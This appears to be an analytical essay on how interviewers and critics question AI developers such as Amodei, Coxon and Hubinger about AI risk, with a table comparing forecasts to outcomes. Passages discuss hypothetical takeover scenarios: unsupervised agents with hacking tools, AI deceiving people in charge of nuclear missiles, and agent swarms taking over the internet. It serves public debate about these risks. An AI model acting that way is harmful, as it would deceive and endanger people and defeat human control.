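Patel doubted that such a negotiation would ever happen. He said his questions in their earlier interview had aged badly because he had assumed a decisive moment would come within two or three years, but AI had just kept improving and spreading. Amodei's reply was less specific than before. He now expected one or a few critical moments, or perhaps a critical window, in which one country or coalition would gain a large military advantage. He added that he didn't want the winner simply to take charge.

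Patel then read him a sentence from his own essay saying that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. Patel said this sounded as though the Chinese Communist Party could not be allowed to survive and the leading company or country should get to decide which governments are permitted.

Amodei answered, "I wasn't necessarily endorsing that view." He said the paragraph had described a stronger position that somebody could take. He himself thought people should worry about authoritarian governments and try to limit their power, but that a commitment to overthrow them all might lead those governments to do dangerous things now. He said the stronger position might still turn out to be right, or it might be too extreme.

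Amodei then offered as a reason for hope that AI might make dictatorship obsolete, as industrialisation had done to feudalism. Patel asked, "Why is that hope?" and suggested that the same history might mean democracy was about to become obsolete. Amodei said, "Right, it could go either way." He then gave a different reason for hope, that AI might make dictatorship so much worse that people would work harder to prevent it.

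Patel's follow-up questions changed two answers. A sentence that sounded like a demand became a possibility Amodei was exploring, and a lesson from history turned out to support neither side. Patel quoted the exact words, said what he thought they implied, and then asked a very short question. Quotation can mislead, since a sentence read aloud by itself may sound firmer than it did in its paragraph. Amodei complained that this had happened to his sentence, and the long interview gave him time to say so.

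Patel was not neutral, even in a long interview. Earlier in the conversation he worried that a jumble of state laws would block AI's benefits, citing a Tennessee bill against training AI to provide emotional support, and pressed Amodei on why Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on such laws. Amodei called the bill "dumb" but thought it would be crazy to forbid states to act for ten years when the federal government had no plan. An interviewer more worried about safety would have pressed Amodei instead on whether asking companies only for transparency was too slow.

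### Three critics in September 2026

Commentators can also question developers in writing. After Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger backed him, much of the commentary was about the companies' motives. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), for example, reported experts' suspicions that the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation. Three other critics asked about the substance of the warnings.

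A friend asked the *Fortune* reporter Emily Forlini what anybody should do about "the impending AI apocalypse". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that the researcher, Coxon, left this question unanswered. He named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, and he produced no emails or screenshots showing executives ignoring a danger. She fears that such a vague warning will create more anxiety than change. But she credits him for forfeiting his shares, and suggests that his lack of detail may make it easier for colleagues to speak up without having to prove anything.

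Coxon has a reasonable reply to the demand for documents. His complaint was that the companies are racing to build superintelligence, which they say openly, so an email proving it would add little. Publishing internal messages could also have breached his confidentiality agreement. His suggestion of a temporary ban on making models more capable partly answers the question of what to do, but Forlini is right that readers can't act on it. Coxon could have said which kinds of training the ban should cover and what would end it without revealing any secrets.

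Newport, a computer scientist, asks in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* which systems Hubinger means. He thinks the dangerous ones are a narrow class of agents. In an agent, an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result to the model, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport thinks they become dangerous when somebody gives them hacking tools, removes the model's safeguards, puts few limits on their actions, and leaves them running unsupervised for days. He says companies could stop developing the dangerous kind with almost no loss of projected revenue, and asks why they don't. He guesses that their leaders believe superintelligence will save the world or destroy it, and see themselves as its prophets.

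His question is good because it replaces "AI" with something a company could stop making. The developers' best answer is that the four features shouldn't be treated as a group. Evaluators remove safeguards and supply hacking tools to find out what a model can do before criminals do. But companies want to sell long unsupervised work. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would do remote work lasting "days, weeks, months", and a company that gave this up would lose much of what its investors are paying for. Newport's claim about revenue is therefore doubtful, and money explains the companies' choice at least as well as prophecy does.

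Newport also answers his own question too confidently. Hubinger was talking about superintelligence and the next decade, while Newport describes the agents of summer 2026. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, which is a respectable opinion, but Hubinger is warning about the possibility that Newport is wrong. In the remarks Newport quotes in full, Hubinger warns about what Anthropic's technology might do. The headline wrongly presents this warning as a threat. Newport also writes that Anthropic's staff have declared they have no interest in stopping, but Hubinger's remarks include no such declaration.

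In *Some of All Fears* (2026), technology writer Andrew Sharp calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable" and says it is irresponsible to spread them to people who are too busy to follow the field. He would treat frontier developers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong", not as scientific authorities. Part of his case is that today's AI leaders are jittery, off-putting and cut off from life outside San Francisco, but those traits have no bearing on whether they are right.

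His questions about mechanism are stronger:

- How would AI make a biological weapon that kills billions, when doing so is extremely difficult in practice?
- How would it launch nuclear missiles, when a launch requires several people to act?
- How would it wipe out bank records, when banks keep backups disconnected from any network?

Of the three objections, developers can best answer the one about biology. Amodei accepts that biological weapons are hard to make, but he worries that AI supplies the missing skill. The other two objections rule out the simplest disaster stories. Someone who still expects AI to cause a nuclear war has to explain how it would persuade or deceive the people in charge of the missiles. Disconnected backups let a bank restore its records, but it may still be unable to take payments for a week.

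The word "unfalsifiable" fits some warnings better than others. Ten years without extinction would hardly count against Hubinger's estimate. But Sharp's main example, Amodei's September warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, is more specific. It includes a mechanism, an amount of damage and a period that ends in September 2027. The word "could" weakens it, because if no attack occurs, Amodei can still say that the agents were capable of one. Evaluators could test for that capability by running the strongest agents against a sealed copy of a large network.

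Sharp also examines Amodei's record. In 2019, Amodei and others at OpenAI thought that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release. This looks like a false alarm, since Amodei himself said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the models of that year could barely produce a coherent paragraph. He also recalled that his group predicted at the time that within five years models would help people write code and earn billions of dollars, and both predictions came true. If his recollection is accurate, he forecast AI's abilities better than its harms. Sharp counts the forecasts of mass unemployment and of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe as further evidence of alarmism, but it is too early to judge either.

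### Questions that produced checkable answers

Some questions have led developers to say things that outsiders could later compare with events.

| Subject of the question | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Froman, March 2025) | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Axios gave the same figure for Anthropic's products in January 2026 |
| Whether Anthropic's mission is just marketing (Froman, March 2025) | Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far | Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause in February 2026 |
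| State laws and the pace of legislation (Patel, February 2026) | Amodei might want stricter rules on biological weapons "later this year" | He asked for binding rules in June, mainly because of a model's hacking ability |

People still quote Amodei's forecast about code because it gives a quantity and a deadline, but it doesn't specify whose code. He was right or a few months early if he meant Anthropic's own code, while Anthropic's figure can't confirm the forecast if he meant all the code in the world. Froman could have removed the doubt by asking him which he meant.

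Froman got the answer about commitments by saying that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, and asking for specific examples. Without that request, Amodei could have simply denied the charge. He gave four examples: Anthropic had worked on interpretability early, trained its models on a written set of principles, delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, and published the first responsible scaling policy. Outsiders can check most of this against published papers and the dates of rival companies' policies, though the reasons for the delay are harder to confirm.

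Questions about money are effective for a similar reason. Fortune (2026) highlighted Patel's interview question about why Anthropic didn't spend more on computing power. Someone who expects a country of geniuses within a few years should, it seems, buy every chip available. Amodei replied that even a slight miscalculation could bankrupt the company. If a company commits to paying $100 billion for computing power in 2027 and the revenue to cover it arrives in 2028, it could go bankrupt even though its forecast was wrong by only a year. The answer showed that Amodei was less sure of the date than his essays might suggest, and Anthropic's later spending will show whether he became more confident.

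Answers about what the speaker has seen or done are the easiest to check. Coxon, for example, told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and hundreds of former colleagues could have contradicted him if that had been false.

An interviewer could make Froman's question about stopping just as checkable by asking Amodei which result on which test would make Anthropic stop training even if OpenAI continued. The interviewer could also ask who outside the company would see that result.
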